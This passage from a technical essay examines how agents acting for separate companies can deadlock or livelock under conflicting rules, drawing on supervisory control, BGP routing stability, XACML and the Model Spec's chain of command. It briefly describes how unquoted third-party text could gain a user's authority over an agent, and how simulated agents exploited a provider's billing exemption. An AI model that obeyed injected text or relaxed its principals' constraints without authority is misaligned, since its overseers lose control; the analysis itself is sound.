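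The condition can also fail when a joint completion exists. Suppose the supplier now ships before payment on credit orders but still requires payment first on card orders, while the hospital's rule stays the same. The agents can now complete an order by *credit*, *ship*, *inspect*, *pay*, but if they start with *card*, they reach the same deadlock as before. The jointly permitted set is not empty, but the condition fails at the history *card* because each company's rules allow a completion from there and the two together allow none. So for rules about the order of actions, the companies need the full condition to hold as well as a nonempty set.

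According to *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020), designers can repair this kind of conflict by computing a third controller, a coordinator that removes the blocking while leaving as much freedom as possible. Here it would forbid card orders. Because a coordinator only takes options away, it cannot breach either company's prohibitions, but it also cannot fix the original version B, which has no path to completion.

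Ramadge and Wonham also point out that two sets of histories never conflict if each contains all the opening parts of its own histories. So if every partial history counts as an acceptable place to stop, the check always succeeds. Version B would pass, because "nothing has happened" would count as a completed order. The list of conditions therefore has to include what counts as finishing.

Separately written rules can also work well together. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two machines feed parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. Separate supervisors keep the buffer from overflowing, keep the third machine from drawing on it when it is empty, and set the order of repairs. Together they have the same effect as a single supervisor with 96 states and 302 transitions, and they are much simpler to design.

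### What the check costs

Each added machine multiplies the number of combined states, so twenty companies with one ten-state machine each would have 10²⁰ combined states. *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017) describes how hard the check is for machines in which the current state and the event determine the next state.

| Machines to combine | Difficulty of the check |
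|---|---|
| Any number, with no events in common | None: if each is nonblocking, so is the combination |
| A fixed number | Efficient (NL-complete) |
| Any number, with exactly one shared event | Probably no efficient general method (NP-complete) |
| Any number, with any shared events | Probably no efficient general method, and at least as hard as the case above (PSPACE-complete) |

Rohloff and Lafortune (2005), in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems*, had found similarly discouraging results for many related problems. They also found that working out control decisions as events occur, which helps with one large system, does not avoid the difficulty with many interacting systems.

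These results describe the worst case. *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control* (2016) notes that optimisation techniques exist, and Masopust cites a checker that handled several practical systems with 100 million states on standard computers. Checking the rules of two companies with short procedures takes a trivial amount of computation. The amount could become a serious problem on a platform where hundreds of companies' agents act on the same orders, but a hospital that deals with each supplier separately can check them one at a time.

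### CAAF: stopping when no solution exists

Zhang's April 2026 paper describes the Convergent AI Agent Framework (CAAF), which looks for conflicts of this kind while language models work on a design. Engineers first write the hard rules in a file that the agents cannot change. One language model divides the problem into parts and others propose values. An ordinary program tests the proposals against the rules, and a reviewing model reads the results and suggests corrections. CAAF locks each value that passes so that a later correction cannot undo it.

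If the reviewer finds that no solution exists, CAAF stops and reports the status FAILED_PARADOX. The reviewer traces the failure to the smallest group of conflicting rules and lists ways to resolve the conflict, with the trade-offs of each. A person chooses one, and an agent changes the rule concerned only as much as needed to remove the conflict. CAAF then records the authorisation and runs again.

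In Zhang's main test, a self-driving car is travelling at 120 km/h when heavy rain cuts its sensors' range to 30 metres. The system must choose a speed for the car to reach within five seconds. To stop within the distance it can see, the car must slow to 55 km/h or less. To avoid braking so hard that the vehicle behind hits it, the car must stay at 84 km/h or more. As in version C, the two ranges do not overlap. CAAF's options were to keep both rules and hand control to the driver, to allow braking at 3.6 m/s² instead of 2.0, or to fit better sensors.

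The second test used the reactor case with four more rules that play no part in the conflict. The table shows how often each system recognised, without a hint in the prompt, that the rules could not all be obeyed.

| System | Car | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Two models debating for three rounds | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| One model checking another's answer | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
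| CAAF, with GPT-4o-mini in every role | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |

Some of the failures were livelocks. Zhang gave GPT-4o-mini the error message after each failed attempt at the car problem and let it try five times. The model did not recognise the conflict in any of the 20 runs. It mostly alternated between 55 and 84 km/h, much as the agents in version C alternate between 30 and 90 days. On the reactor problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 could call the same rule-testing program that CAAF uses, but it used all eight permitted attempts in every run, breaking one rule as it fixed another. Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, used the program to identify the three conflicting rules in all 20 runs. CAAF's advantage over Opus 4 with the program was its lower cost, less than half a cent per trial compared with about 50 cents. All these models were old by late 2026, so the scores for models working alone may be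 a poor guide to how current models would perform.

The evidence that CAAF recognises impossible rules is fairly good for these two problems, but there is less evidence that it avoids false alarms. Zhang ran a solvable version of the car problem 20 times. CAAF found a valid speed every time, but always on its first proposal, so the test does not show whether the reviewer would give up too early when a solution is hard to find. Zhang also prepared a solvable version of the reactor problem, which would have been a harder test, but left it out of the reported results.

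CAAF uses a language model rather than a mathematical solver to decide when no solution exists. The testing program can show that one proposal breaks a rule, but a run of failed proposals does not prove that every proposal would fail. A solver can supply that proof for many kinds of rule, and Zhang notes that CAAF could use one. The hospital's and supplier's rules are ranges and short sequences, so a solver would be the better choice for them.

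CAAF also assumes that one organisation owns all the rules and has a board that can approve a change to any of them. The hospital and the supplier share no such board. If one person had to choose between raising the hospital's 30 days and lowering the supplier's 90, that person could authorise only one of the changes. CAAF would therefore have to present the options to both organisations.

### Translating written policies into logic

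Zhang's tests began with rules that were already in mathematical form. Most company policies are in ordinary prose, so somebody has to translate them. If the translation is stricter than the policy, the check may report a conflict that does not exist, which the companies would then have to discuss. If it is looser, the check may miss a real conflict, and the agents will stall after deployment.

In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models translate English statements into exactly the right logic. They used a solver to test whether each translation was logically equivalent to a reference answer, so different wording with the same meaning counted as correct. Their best model, a small one they trained for the task, was right at the first attempt 44% of the time, compared with 16% for the same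 model without the extra training. At least one of the trained model's ten attempts was right in 55% of cases. These figures come from small models and a set of general reasoning problems, so a leading model translating a purchasing policy might do considerably better. But even a model with 95% accuracy per rule would translate a list of twenty rules entirely correctly only about 36% of the time, if its errors were independent.

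Hou and colleagues also used disagreement between translations as a warning sign. They had a larger model translate the same statement ten times and grouped the translations that had the same logical meaning. The largest group was usually correct when it dominated, but it was much less reliable when the translations were spread over many groups. A company could translate each rule in its policy several times and send the rules whose translations disagree to a person. This would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

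Another method is to translate the formal rule back into English. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) divides a policy into numbered requirements and checks that every requirement has a formal rule (coverage) and that every formal rule has a requirement to justify it (faithfulness). The model that translates back does not see the original sentence, so it cannot copy it. The method in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) is similar, but a separate model call compares the rule with its source sentence and sends doubtful rules to a person. Its researchers judged outputs for 714 sentences without knowing which system had produced each output. They argue that the usual score, which requires a word-for-word match with one annotator's rules, understates how good the translations are.

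Some errors produce no warning when the rule runs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* points out that a wrong assumption about the facts available to a rule can leave it with nothing to match. For instance, the hospital's payment rule might look for a field called "inspected" when the shared system calls it "quality check", so the rule would never apply. Test cases can catch such errors. Before engineers put a rule into use in CAAF, they run it on examples that they know to be valid and invalid. The hospital could likewise confirm that its retention rule accepts 29 days and rejects 31, and that its payment rule blocks an order nobody has inspected.

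Translating the policy once and reusing the result is safer than having a model reinterpret the policy for every decision. In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a model converts the policy into a logic program once, and a solver then applies the program to the facts of each case. The researchers tested this on queries reworded in six ways, for example by adding distractions or a frustrated tone. The solver applies the same rules each time, but a language model still has to extract the facts from the query and may get them wrong.

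### Rules that are secret, changing or too strict

The check needs both sets of rules, and companies may not want to share them. A supplier that reveals the lowest price it may accept will probably be paid only that price, and internet providers generally keep their routing policies private. The two companies could give their rules to a third party that reports only whether both sets can be obeyed. Even that answer reveals something if either company can ask repeatedly. By changing its own minimum retention period each time, the supplier could find the other company's maximum, anywhere from 1 to 365 days, in at most nine checks. The third party would have to limit the number of checks, or at least tell each company when the other asks for one.

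A successful check applies only to the rules as they stood at the time. For conditions on outcomes, only a new or stricter rule calls for another check, because loosening a rule can only enlarge the set of outcomes that both sets of rules permit. For rules about the order of actions, loosening also calls for another check, because it can create a dead end. In the credit example, the deadlock would return if the coordinator stopped forbidding card orders. Rules can also change while an order is in progress. Suppose the supplier withdraws credit terms after accepting an order but before shipping it. The new rules might work for future orders placed on other terms but leave this one stuck, so the companies should run the check from the current state of every open order as well as from the start.

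The check may also report a conflict that exists only in the rules' wording. Suppose the hospital limits records to 30 days because they name the staff who signed for each delivery. If the shared system deleted the names on day 30 and kept the rest until day 90, both companies would get what they need, but the hospital's rule as written would still forbid this. In version B, the hospital may only want to know that the goods are sound before it pays. An inspector at the supplier's warehouse could confirm that. Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the inspection, might also satisfy both companies.

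The calculation cannot reveal these purposes, but it can show people which few sentences to reconsider and which unwritten assumptions the conflict depends on, such as the assumption that inspection must take place at the hospital. Only the principal that wrote a rule may decide to read it more loosely. If the hospital's agent decides that the 30 days applied only to the names, it has relaxed a hard constraint without authority, even if the hospital would have agreed.

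## Limiting which rules operators may write: the example of internet routing

To compare two companies' rules, somebody has to see both sets, and the work can grow quickly as more companies join. The alternative is to limit in advance the kinds of rules anyone may write, so that any permitted rules work together and nobody has to compare them. The networks that make up the internet have roughly followed such limits for decades, largely because doing so suits them commercially.

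### How networks choose paths

The internet consists of thousands of networks run separately by telephone companies, universities and other organisations. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) puts their number at 11,500 or more in the spring of 2001. Data often has to cross several networks to reach its destination, and the networks find paths for it through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network that has a path to a destination announces it to its neighbours, with a list of the networks along the way. A neighbour that adopts the path adds itself to the list and may announce the longer path in turn. If a network drops a path, it withdraws the announcement, and neighbours that relied on it have to choose again.

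Each network's operator writes two kinds of rule. A ranking is a preference that determines which of the available paths the network uses, and a filter is a hard constraint on which paths it accepts or passes on. BGP lets a ranking override path length, so a network may choose a long path through a customer that pays it over a short path through a company it has to pay.

Varadhan and colleagues pointed out in the 1990s that this freedom can keep the networks switching paths forever, even when each network's ranking makes sense on its own.

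### The stable paths problem

Simpler routing protocols compute shortest paths. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, asked what BGP computes instead, and their answer is the stable paths problem. It has three ingredients:

- a map of networks and the links between them, in which network 0 is the destination;
- for every other network, a set of permitted paths to 0;
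- for every other network, a ranking of its permitted paths, with "no path" at the bottom.

A solution assigns each network *u* a path π(*u*) such that

π(*u*) = the path that *u* ranks highest among its permitted paths of the form "*u*, then π(*v*)", where *v* is a neighbour of *u*.

In a solution, no network can get a path it ranks higher while its neighbours keep theirs. A solution may not be the best outcome for the networks as a whole. If no solution exists, BGP never settles, because in every state at least one network's rules require it to switch paths.

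### BAD GADGET

BAD GADGET is Griffin and colleagues' name for a small problem of this kind that has no solution. Their 2002 version has four networks besides the destination. *Implications of Autonomy for the Expressiveness of Policy Routing* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) uses a version with three, each of which has a direct link to the destination, network 0, but prefers a route through a neighbour.

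| Network | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→3→0 | 1→0 |
| 2 | 2→1→0 | 2→0 |
| 3 | 3→2→0 | 3→0 |

Filters exclude all other paths, so a network can use its first-choice path only while the neighbour on that path uses its own direct link. Suppose network 2 starts with its first choice and the other two networks use their direct links.

| Step | Change | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
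|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1→0 | 2→1→0 | 3→0 |
| 1 | Network 3 is using its direct link, so network 1 takes its first choice | 1→3→0 | 2→1→0 | 3→0 |
| 2 | Network 2 has lost its path through 1 and falls back | 1→3→0 | 2→0 | 3→0 |
| 3 | Network 3 can now go through 2 | 1→3→0 | 2→0 | 3→2→0 |
| 4 | Network 1 has lost its path through 3 and falls back | 1→0 | 2→0 | 3→2→0 |
| 5 | Network 2 can again go through 1 | 1→0 | 2→1→0 | 3→2→0 |
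| 6 | Network 3 has lost its path through 2 and falls back | 1→0 | 2→1→0 | 3→0 |

After step 6 the networks are back where they started, and the cycle repeats. Each network followed its own ranking whenever it made a change.

The system cannot settle, whatever order the networks move in. In a stable state, each network would use its direct link exactly when its preferred neighbour does not use its own. If network 1 uses its direct link, then network 3 does not, so network 2 does, so network 1 does not, which is a contradiction. Assuming that network 1 does not use its direct link leads to a contradiction in the same way.

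BAD GADGET is a livelock, but it differs from version C of the hospital's order, where no retention period satisfies both companies. In BAD GADGET, all three networks could reach the destination over their direct links without breaking a filter, so the jointly permitted set is not empty. The networks leave that outcome only because each switches to a path it ranks higher whenever one appears.

Feamster and colleagues write that the switching also hurts performance, can disconnect parts of the internet from each other, and produces an endless stream of updates that makes real faults harder to diagnose. Some networks suppress updates about paths that change too often, but Griffin and colleagues point out that this slows the oscillation without stopping it.

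### Dispute wheels

Griffin and colleagues traced such oscillations to a pattern in the rankings that they call a dispute wheel. It is a ring of networks *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ in which each network *u*ᵢ has

- a path Qᵢ to the destination, which forms a spoke of the wheel;
- a path Rᵢ to the next network in the ring, which forms part of the rim;
- a ranking that puts "Rᵢ, then Qᵢ₊₁" at least as high as Qᵢ.

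Every network in the ring thus ranks the route through the next network and along that network's spoke at least as high as its own spoke. In BAD GADGET, the spokes are the three direct links and the rim runs from 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1.

Griffin and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of BGP, that if the rankings contain no dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable assignment of paths. They also proved that the networks reach it regardless of the order in which their messages arrive, and that they will still settle if any set of links fails. To see why the networks must settle, suppose that some never do. Pick one whose path sometimes leads straight into the settled part of the internet. That direct path is the worst of the paths it keeps returning to, and the best of them runs through another unsettled network of the same kind. The same holds for that network, and so on. Because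 there are finitely many networks, the chain must eventually return to one it has already visited, forming a dispute wheel.

Networks that always prefer the shortest path can't form a dispute wheel. Let *c* be the length of a path. A wheel would require *c*(Rᵢ) + *c*(Qᵢ₊₁) ≤ *c*(Qᵢ) for every network in the ring, where Qᵢ is the network's spoke and Rᵢ is the part of the rim that leads to the next network. Adding these inequalities cancels the spokes and leaves a rim of total length zero or less, which is impossible.

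A dispute wheel does not always cause trouble. Griffin and colleagues give an example, NAUGHTY GADGET, that has a wheel and a single solution, although the networks may oscillate for an arbitrarily long time before reaching it. Feamster and colleagues give another in which the networks always settle, whatever filters they add. A ban on wheels would therefore forbid some combinations of rules that work.

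Deciding whether any solution exists is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method. The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. It represents "true" and "false" with the two solutions to a problem called DISAGREE, in which two networks each prefer to go through the other. There are two solutions because either network can use its direct link while the other goes through it. The proof then attaches a copy of BAD GADGET to each condition in the puzzle, so the whole system can settle only if some choice of true and false meets every condition.

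Looking for wheels also requires every operator's rankings at once, just as testing the nonconflicting condition requires all the supervisors together. Gao and Rexford doubted that operators would disclose their policies or keep a shared register of them up to date. Even if checking the register revealed no problem, one failed link can turn a solvable system into one with no solution.

### The Gao-Rexford conditions

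Gao and Rexford therefore looked for limits that operators could follow without showing one another their policies. They based these limits, listed below, on the contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while two peers carry traffic between their respective customers without charge.

1. Preference: a network prefers any path through a customer to any path through a peer or provider.
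2. Passing on: a network may announce paths learned from customers to everyone, but paths learned from peers or providers only to its customers.
3. No cycles: no network is its own indirect customer. If A buys from B and B buys from C, then C does not buy from A.

These conditions exclude BAD GADGET. Suppose network 0 is a customer of the other three. Network 1 may prefer the path through 3 to its direct link only if 3 is also its customer. Likewise, 1 must be a customer of 2, and 2 a customer of 3, so the three would be paying one another in a circle. If network 3 is not a customer of 1, network 1 must use its direct link. Network 2 then goes through 1, network 3 uses its direct link, and the switching stops.

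The general proof works through the networks twice. Since there are no cycles, one can list them so that each comes after all its customers.

- Going up the list, each network with a path through a customer picks the best such path. Its customers have already made their choices, and a customer that has only a peer's or provider's path may not offer it upwards. Nothing that a peer or provider offers later can displace the choice, because customers' paths rank higher. The network has settled for good.
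- Going back down the list, each remaining network has to use a peer or a provider. Its peers may offer only customers' paths, which settled on the way up. Its providers have settled too, either on the way up or earlier on the way down. Every path on offer is therefore final, and the network can make a final choice.

Real networks don't take turns in this order, but Gao and Rexford show that the networks reach the same state in any order, as long as each one keeps getting turns.

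An operator can follow the first two conditions knowing only its own contracts. The third depends on everyone's contracts, but it can be checked quickly with just a register of who buys from whom. Each operator may rank its customers against one another, and its providers against one another, however it likes, without revealing those rankings. The guarantee still holds if any network or link is lost. The check has to be repeated only when a contract is added or changed.

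Gao and Rexford observed that these conditions matched ordinary commercial practice, and suggested that this might explain why nobody had yet seen the internet diverge. Answers from about 100 operators in *A survey of interdomain routing policies* (2013) also suggested that violations were exceptions, though the sample covered few of the world's networks and the answers were self-reported.

### Settling in the wrong state

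Networks can also settle into a state that their operators did not want. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005), a memo in the series that documents internet standards, describes an example in which network 1 pays for a main link to network 4 and a backup link to network 2. Network 2 is a customer of network 3, and networks 3 and 4 are peers. Network 1 has asked network 2 to use the backup link only if there is no other path.

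1. In normal operation, network 3 reaches network 1 through 4 and announces this path to network 2. Network 2 uses it, so the backup link stays empty, as intended.
2. The main link fails. Network 2 switches to the backup link and announces that path to network 3, which passes it on to 4. All traffic for network 1 now uses the backup link, again as intended.
3. Engineers repair the main link, and network 4 offers its path to network 3 again. But network 3 now has a path through its customer, network 2, and prefers it to a path through a peer. It therefore keeps the backup path and tells network 2 nothing new. Traffic from networks 2 and 3 stays on the backup link.

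A monitor for livelock would detect no problem, since every network has a working path and none is switching. To restore the intended paths, network 1's operator has to shut down the backup link while it is carrying traffic. In a variant with two backup providers, the operator has to shut down both backup links at the same time, although only one is in use. The operator is unlikely to guess this, because the cause lies in other networks' private rankings. *BGP Wedgies, and how to avoid them* (Griffin, 2018) says that in the worst case, no single group of operators knows enough to find the fault.

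The cause is a dispute wheel of two networks. Network 2 ranks the path through 3 above the backup link, and network 3 ranks the path through 2 above the path through 4. This is another instance of DISAGREE, and the failure of the main link moved the system from one solution to the other. Network 2 had also broken the preference condition, at its customer's request, by ranking a provider's path above a customer's.

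Gao and Rexford have a rule for backup links that would prevent this. Every network ranks any path that contains a backup link below all paths without one, wherever the link is on the path. Network 3 would then return to network 4 after the repair. But a network cannot tell by itself which distant links are backups, so the announcement of such a path has to carry a label. The operators have to cooperate and disclose slightly more than the basic conditions require.

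### What operators give up

The Gao-Rexford conditions restrict real business decisions. Feamster and colleagues cite a case from 2001, when the provider PSINet stopped exchanging traffic directly with AboveNet, another provider. AboveNet then paid a third company, Verio, to carry its traffic to PSINet's customers. Verio had not previously treated AboveNet as a customer, but under the preference condition it would have had to start preferring AboveNet's paths, whether or not they suited its own traffic.

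Feamster and colleagues asked how much freedom to rank paths operators could keep if limits on rankings had to prevent oscillation, operators could filter paths however they liked, and each network's ranking was checked separately. They assumed that the limits would be the same for every network and would still make sense as new networks joined. They proved that if such limits ever let a network prefer a path to one at least two steps shorter, some combination of permitted rankings and filters will oscillate. If the difference is only one step, a dispute wheel becomes possible. That leaves operators with little more than a choice among paths of equal length.

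Even limits that sound modest can fail to guarantee stable routing. If each network ranks only its neighbours and ignores the rest of the path, a stable assignment always exists when there are no filters, but the networks may never reach it. With some combinations of filters, no stable assignment exists.

Gao and Rexford can allow more freedom in ranking because they restrict what networks pass on and rely on the contracts, taken together, having no cycles.

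### A comparable restriction for AI agents

For agents that trade with each other, a restriction of this kind could start from a fixed list of steps, such as *order*, *ship*, *inspect*, *pay*. A company could make any step wait for an earlier step on the list, but not for a later one. This would prevent circular waits, because the earliest unfinished step would be waiting only for steps that were already complete. Computer scientists apply the same idea to contention, and *DPBench* cites the classical result that programs cannot deadlock if they all take shared resources in one fixed order. Each company could check its own rules against the list without showing them to anyone.

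This would prevent the deadlock in version B. The hospital's rule, to pay only after inspection, fits the list, but the supplier's rule, to ship only after payment, does not. The supplier could withdraw its own rule to trade on these terms without anyone breaching a legitimate constraint, but it would lose its protection against customers who don't pay. Adding a step in which the hospital puts the money in escrow before the supplier ships would restore much of that protection.

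Version C would need a limit on the numbers companies may set. A platform could forbid companies from requiring that records be kept for more than 30 days or deleted in fewer than 30. Keeping records for exactly 30 days would then satisfy every company, whatever its other rules. The platform would not allow the supplier's 90-day minimum. If a law imposed that minimum, the supplier could not drop it and would have to stay off the platform.

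Routing was an easier case because operators mostly had a financial reason to follow the Gao-Rexford conditions already. A network earns money by sending traffic through a customer, and it would earn nothing by carrying traffic between two of its providers. Cycles of customers and providers are also rare, because networks usually buy from larger ones. By contrast, a rule that fixes the order of shipping and payment puts a risk on either the buyer or the seller, and the company that bears it has a reason to refuse. Somebody with enough market power, such as a large buyer or a trading platform, would probably have to insist on the rule.

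The other difference is that the routing restriction limits preferences among workable options. A network that has to accept its second-choice path still delivers its traffic. A hospital that may not pay before inspection has no second choice, so a limit on preferences would not help it.

### Proposals for AI agents

No one appears to have published a set of limits that operators of AI agents could each follow privately, with a proof that their agents would then settle. Relevant work is spread over several fields, so one may still exist. The nearest proposals either compare the agents' rules or put one designer in charge.

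In *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026) consider programs from different developers that adjust the same setting in a mobile phone network. Each program has a range of acceptable results and acts only when a measurement falls outside that range. If all the ranges overlap, the programs share control. If not, the program with the highest priority controls the setting. The same check for overlap distinguishes version A from version C, and it requires knowing every program's range.

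Their simulation also showed that two programs' rules can allow a common outcome that the network cannot produce. One program was designed for high data throughput and the other for saving energy, and each had an acceptable range of 10 megabits per second either side of its target. When the targets were up to 17 megabits per second apart, the programs shared control with almost no violations. When the targets were 18 to 20 apart, the ranges still overlapped, but none of the network's available settings produced a result inside the overlap, and violations rose to about 5.8% on the researchers' measure.

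*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) takes the second approach. A designer writes one workflow for all the language-model agents, and software derives each agent's part from it so that the agents cannot deadlock. This suits a single organisation, but the hospital and the supplier would first have to agree on the whole workflow.

Language-model agents may eventually run internet routing too. In *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane*, Pereira, Sherry and Thaker (2026) gave agents their organisations' contracts and let them choose paths in a simulated internet. In one test, an agent had to minimise the cost of using two providers. The more expensive provider ignored the busiest 10% of traffic samples when calculating its bill, and agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 worked out that they could send short bursts through it without being charged for them.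 The Gao-Rexford conditions would allow this because they don't restrict the choice between two providers. The test examined only one network's choices, so it could not reveal a dispute wheel. The researchers describe negotiation among agents with separate and possibly inconsistent objectives as largely unexplored, and they propose no limits on the agents' policies that would guarantee a stable result.

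## Precedence rules: deciding in advance whose rule wins

Checking the rules and limiting what rules operators may write don't remove every conflict. The conflict in Version C remains if a law imposes the supplier's 90 days and the hospital insists on its 30. The principals can still prevent a stall by agreeing on a precedence rule, which specifies in advance whose constraint the agents will set aside. This works even when the jointly permitted set is empty, because the agents no longer have to satisfy every principal.

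### One agent or two

A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions to the same agent. If a ward manager asks the hospital's agent to pay for gloves early to earn a discount, but the hospital requires an inspection before payment, the agent waits for the inspection because the hospital outranks the manager.

If the same request comes from the supplier's agent, each agent puts its own company's rule first and the order is deadlocked. Making either agent's ranking more detailed would not help, because neither ranking has a gap. Both agents need to apply a single ranking that covers both companies' rules.

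| Rule the hospital's agent puts first | Rule the supplier's agent puts first | Version B (payment and shipping) | Version C (retention setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's | Supplier's | Deadlock | Endless resets between 30 and 90 |
| Hospital's | Hospital's | Ship, inspect, pay | Stays at 30 |
| Supplier's | Supplier's | Pay, ship, inspect | Stays at 90 |
| Supplier's | Hospital's | The hospital may pay while the supplier ships, so both lose their protection | Endless resets, with each agent writing the other company's number |

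The last row shows that two agents can livelock even when each yields to the other, just as they do when neither yields. The stall ends only in the two middle rows, and in both, one company goes without something its rules require.

### How access-control systems combine rules

Software that controls access to files and services has long had to merge rules from several authors. XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) is a standard for writing such rules, published by the industry body OASIS. When a program checks whether someone may perform an action on a resource, each policy that covers the request returns "permit" or "deny", and a combining algorithm turns the results into one decision. The standard defines several of these algorithms, including these four.

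- Deny-overrides: a single "deny" outweighs any number of "permits".
- Permit-overrides: a single "permit" outweighs any number of "denies".
- First-applicable: the engine goes through the policies in a fixed order and takes the first answer it gets.
- Only-one-applicable: if exactly one policy covers the request, its answer stands. If two or more do, the engine returns an error called "indeterminate", even if they would have agreed.

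Suppose the hospital's policy and the supplier's policy each permit or deny every request. Deny-overrides then permits only the requests that both policies permit. Permit-overrides permits any request that at least one of them permits. First-applicable permits whatever the policy listed first permits.

The two companies could put both policies into one engine that guards their shared system. In version B, the hospital's policy would forbid payment before inspection, the supplier's would forbid shipping before payment, and each would permit every other step. In version C, the engine would decide on requests to change the retention setting.

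| Algorithm | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | The engine refuses both *ship* and *pay*, so the order deadlocks | The engine refuses every change, so the setting stays where it was |
| Permit-overrides | The engine allows both steps, and whichever company moves first gives up its protection | The engine allows any value up to 30 or from 90 upwards, so the resets continue |
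| First-applicable, hospital first | Ship, inspect, pay | Only values up to 30 |
| First-applicable, supplier first | Pay, ship, inspect | Only values from 90 upwards |
| Only-one-applicable | An error at every step | An error at every change |

Deny-overrides enforces every principal's prohibitions, which makes it the natural choice for anyone who wants to keep them all. In version B, it blocks both the payment and the shipment. In version C, it ends the livelock by preventing either agent from changing the setting. If the setting was 30 when the companies switched the engine on, the supplier continues to lose records it must keep, even though the engine's log contains only correct refusals.

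The outcome also depends on which action the engine checks. If it checks each deletion instead of the setting, the supplier wins, even though neither company has changed its rule. When the hospital's agent asks to delete a record on day 30, the supplier's policy returns "deny", and deny-overrides keeps the record. The hospital's rule is an obligation to delete, and deny-overrides always favours a prohibition over an obligation that conflicts with it.

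A conflict between two obligations is worse, since there may be nothing to deny. XACML lets a policy attach duties to its decision, such as "permit, and record the access", which the surrounding software must carry out. The combining algorithm merges the decisions but does not check whether the duties can be performed together. If one policy attached a duty to set the retention period to 30 and the other to set it to 90, the engine could return "permit" with both duties.

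Of the four, only-one-applicable makes a conflict between companies easiest to see. It favours neither company, and anyone who reads its error message can at least learn that two policies cover the same request. But it raises the error for harmless requests too, so it would be hard to use in a system where both companies have rules on almost everything.

### Higher, later, more specific

Courts have resolved conflicts between rules for much longer than software has, and lawyers summarise their practice in three Latin maxims. Under *lex superior*, the rule from the higher authority wins, so a constitution beats a statute. Under *lex posterior*, the later rule wins, on the theory that the lawmaker changed its mind. Under *lex specialis*, the more specific rule wins, as an exception to the general one. The maxims can conflict. When a later general rule contradicts an earlier specific one, lawyers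 usually keep the earlier rule as an exception, although they may decide otherwise if the lawmaker clearly meant to override it.

All three precedence rules are much less useful between the hospital and the supplier. Neither company has authority over the other. If the later rule won, each company could win by reissuing its own, and the livelock would continue with the companies reissuing rules instead of the agents changing the retention setting. Specificity would help slightly more. If the hospital had limited its 30-day rule to staff names, that rule would be more specific than the supplier's and would count as an exception to it.

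The maxims assume that the rules come from one legal order, but international law has no common legislator. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a later treaty prevails over an earlier one on the same subject between states that are parties to both. But a state that has made incompatible promises to different states remains bound to each of them and is responsible for whichever promise it breaks.

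### Policies that rank other policies

A meta-policy is a policy about other policies. It can rank particular rules by name, whereas a combining algorithm applies one formula to everything. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, use meta-policies in a prototype called AgenticRei. The prototype intercepts each action an agent tries to take, including messages to other agents, and reduces it to the actor, the action and its target. A logic engine outside the language model then permits or prohibits the action. If the engine finds no rule or fails, AgenticRei prohibits the action.

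In their main example, an organisation prohibits every agent from exporting regulated datasets. A second rule permits the export if the agent presents a waiver from a compliance authority named in the policy. Both rules apply to an agent with a waiver, so a third statement gives the permission priority over the prohibition. The prohibition still applies to an agent with no waiver or with one from an unrecognised issuer.

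Joshi and colleagues argue that this is better than a bare priority number or the order in which an engine happens to read its rules, because an auditor can see which rule outranks which. A higher authority can also make rules about the ranking itself. XACML policies can attach duties, although Joshi and colleagues describe XACML as covering only permissions and prohibitions. AgenticRei treats duties more fully. It can give a duty a deadline and raise an alarm if the agent misses it, and its policy language includes dispensations, which release an agent from a duty in stated circumstances. In Version C, the hospital could use a dispensation to release its agent from the duty to delete records that a supplier must keep by law.

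The prototype decides in under 10 milliseconds on one machine, but it only simulates the credential check and does not yet run inside commercial agent software. The larger limitation is that the prohibition, the permission and the ranking in the export example all belong to one organisation. If the hospital and the supplier each wrote a meta-policy that put its own rules first, the two meta-policies would conflict. A third policy that ranked them would need an author whom both organisations accept, which they lacked to begin with.

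### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank principals

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out a chain of command with five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root (fixed rules from OpenAI), system (rules that OpenAI can vary between products), developer, user and guideline (defaults that context alone can override). The model collects every instruction that might apply, then discards those that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher instruction (*lex superior*), those that a later message at the same level supersedes (*lex posterior*), and those that look like mistakes.

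Material with no authority, including tool output and quoted text, ranks below all five levels. The model should ignore instructions in this material unless a higher instruction delegates authority to them. If the hospital's software delivers the supplier's messages as tool output, the hospital's agent can use them as information but doesn't have to obey them. But OpenAI also describes the user role as a catch-all for data that a developer wants the model to see. A developer who pasted the supplier's messages into that role without quotation marks would give the supplier's agent the authority of a user. The supplier's agent could then override the model's ordinary defaults, but it would still rank below the hospital, so the payment rule should hold.

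Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the 2025 and October 2026 editions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He noted two changes. The principle of limiting side effects moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it, and a new provision says the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. Under that provision, the hospital's agent could not have a sub-agent make the payment that it may not make itself.

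According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new edition also has a rule that preferences the model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. An agent that noticed the hospital had often been relaxed about late inspections would still have to apply the written rule.

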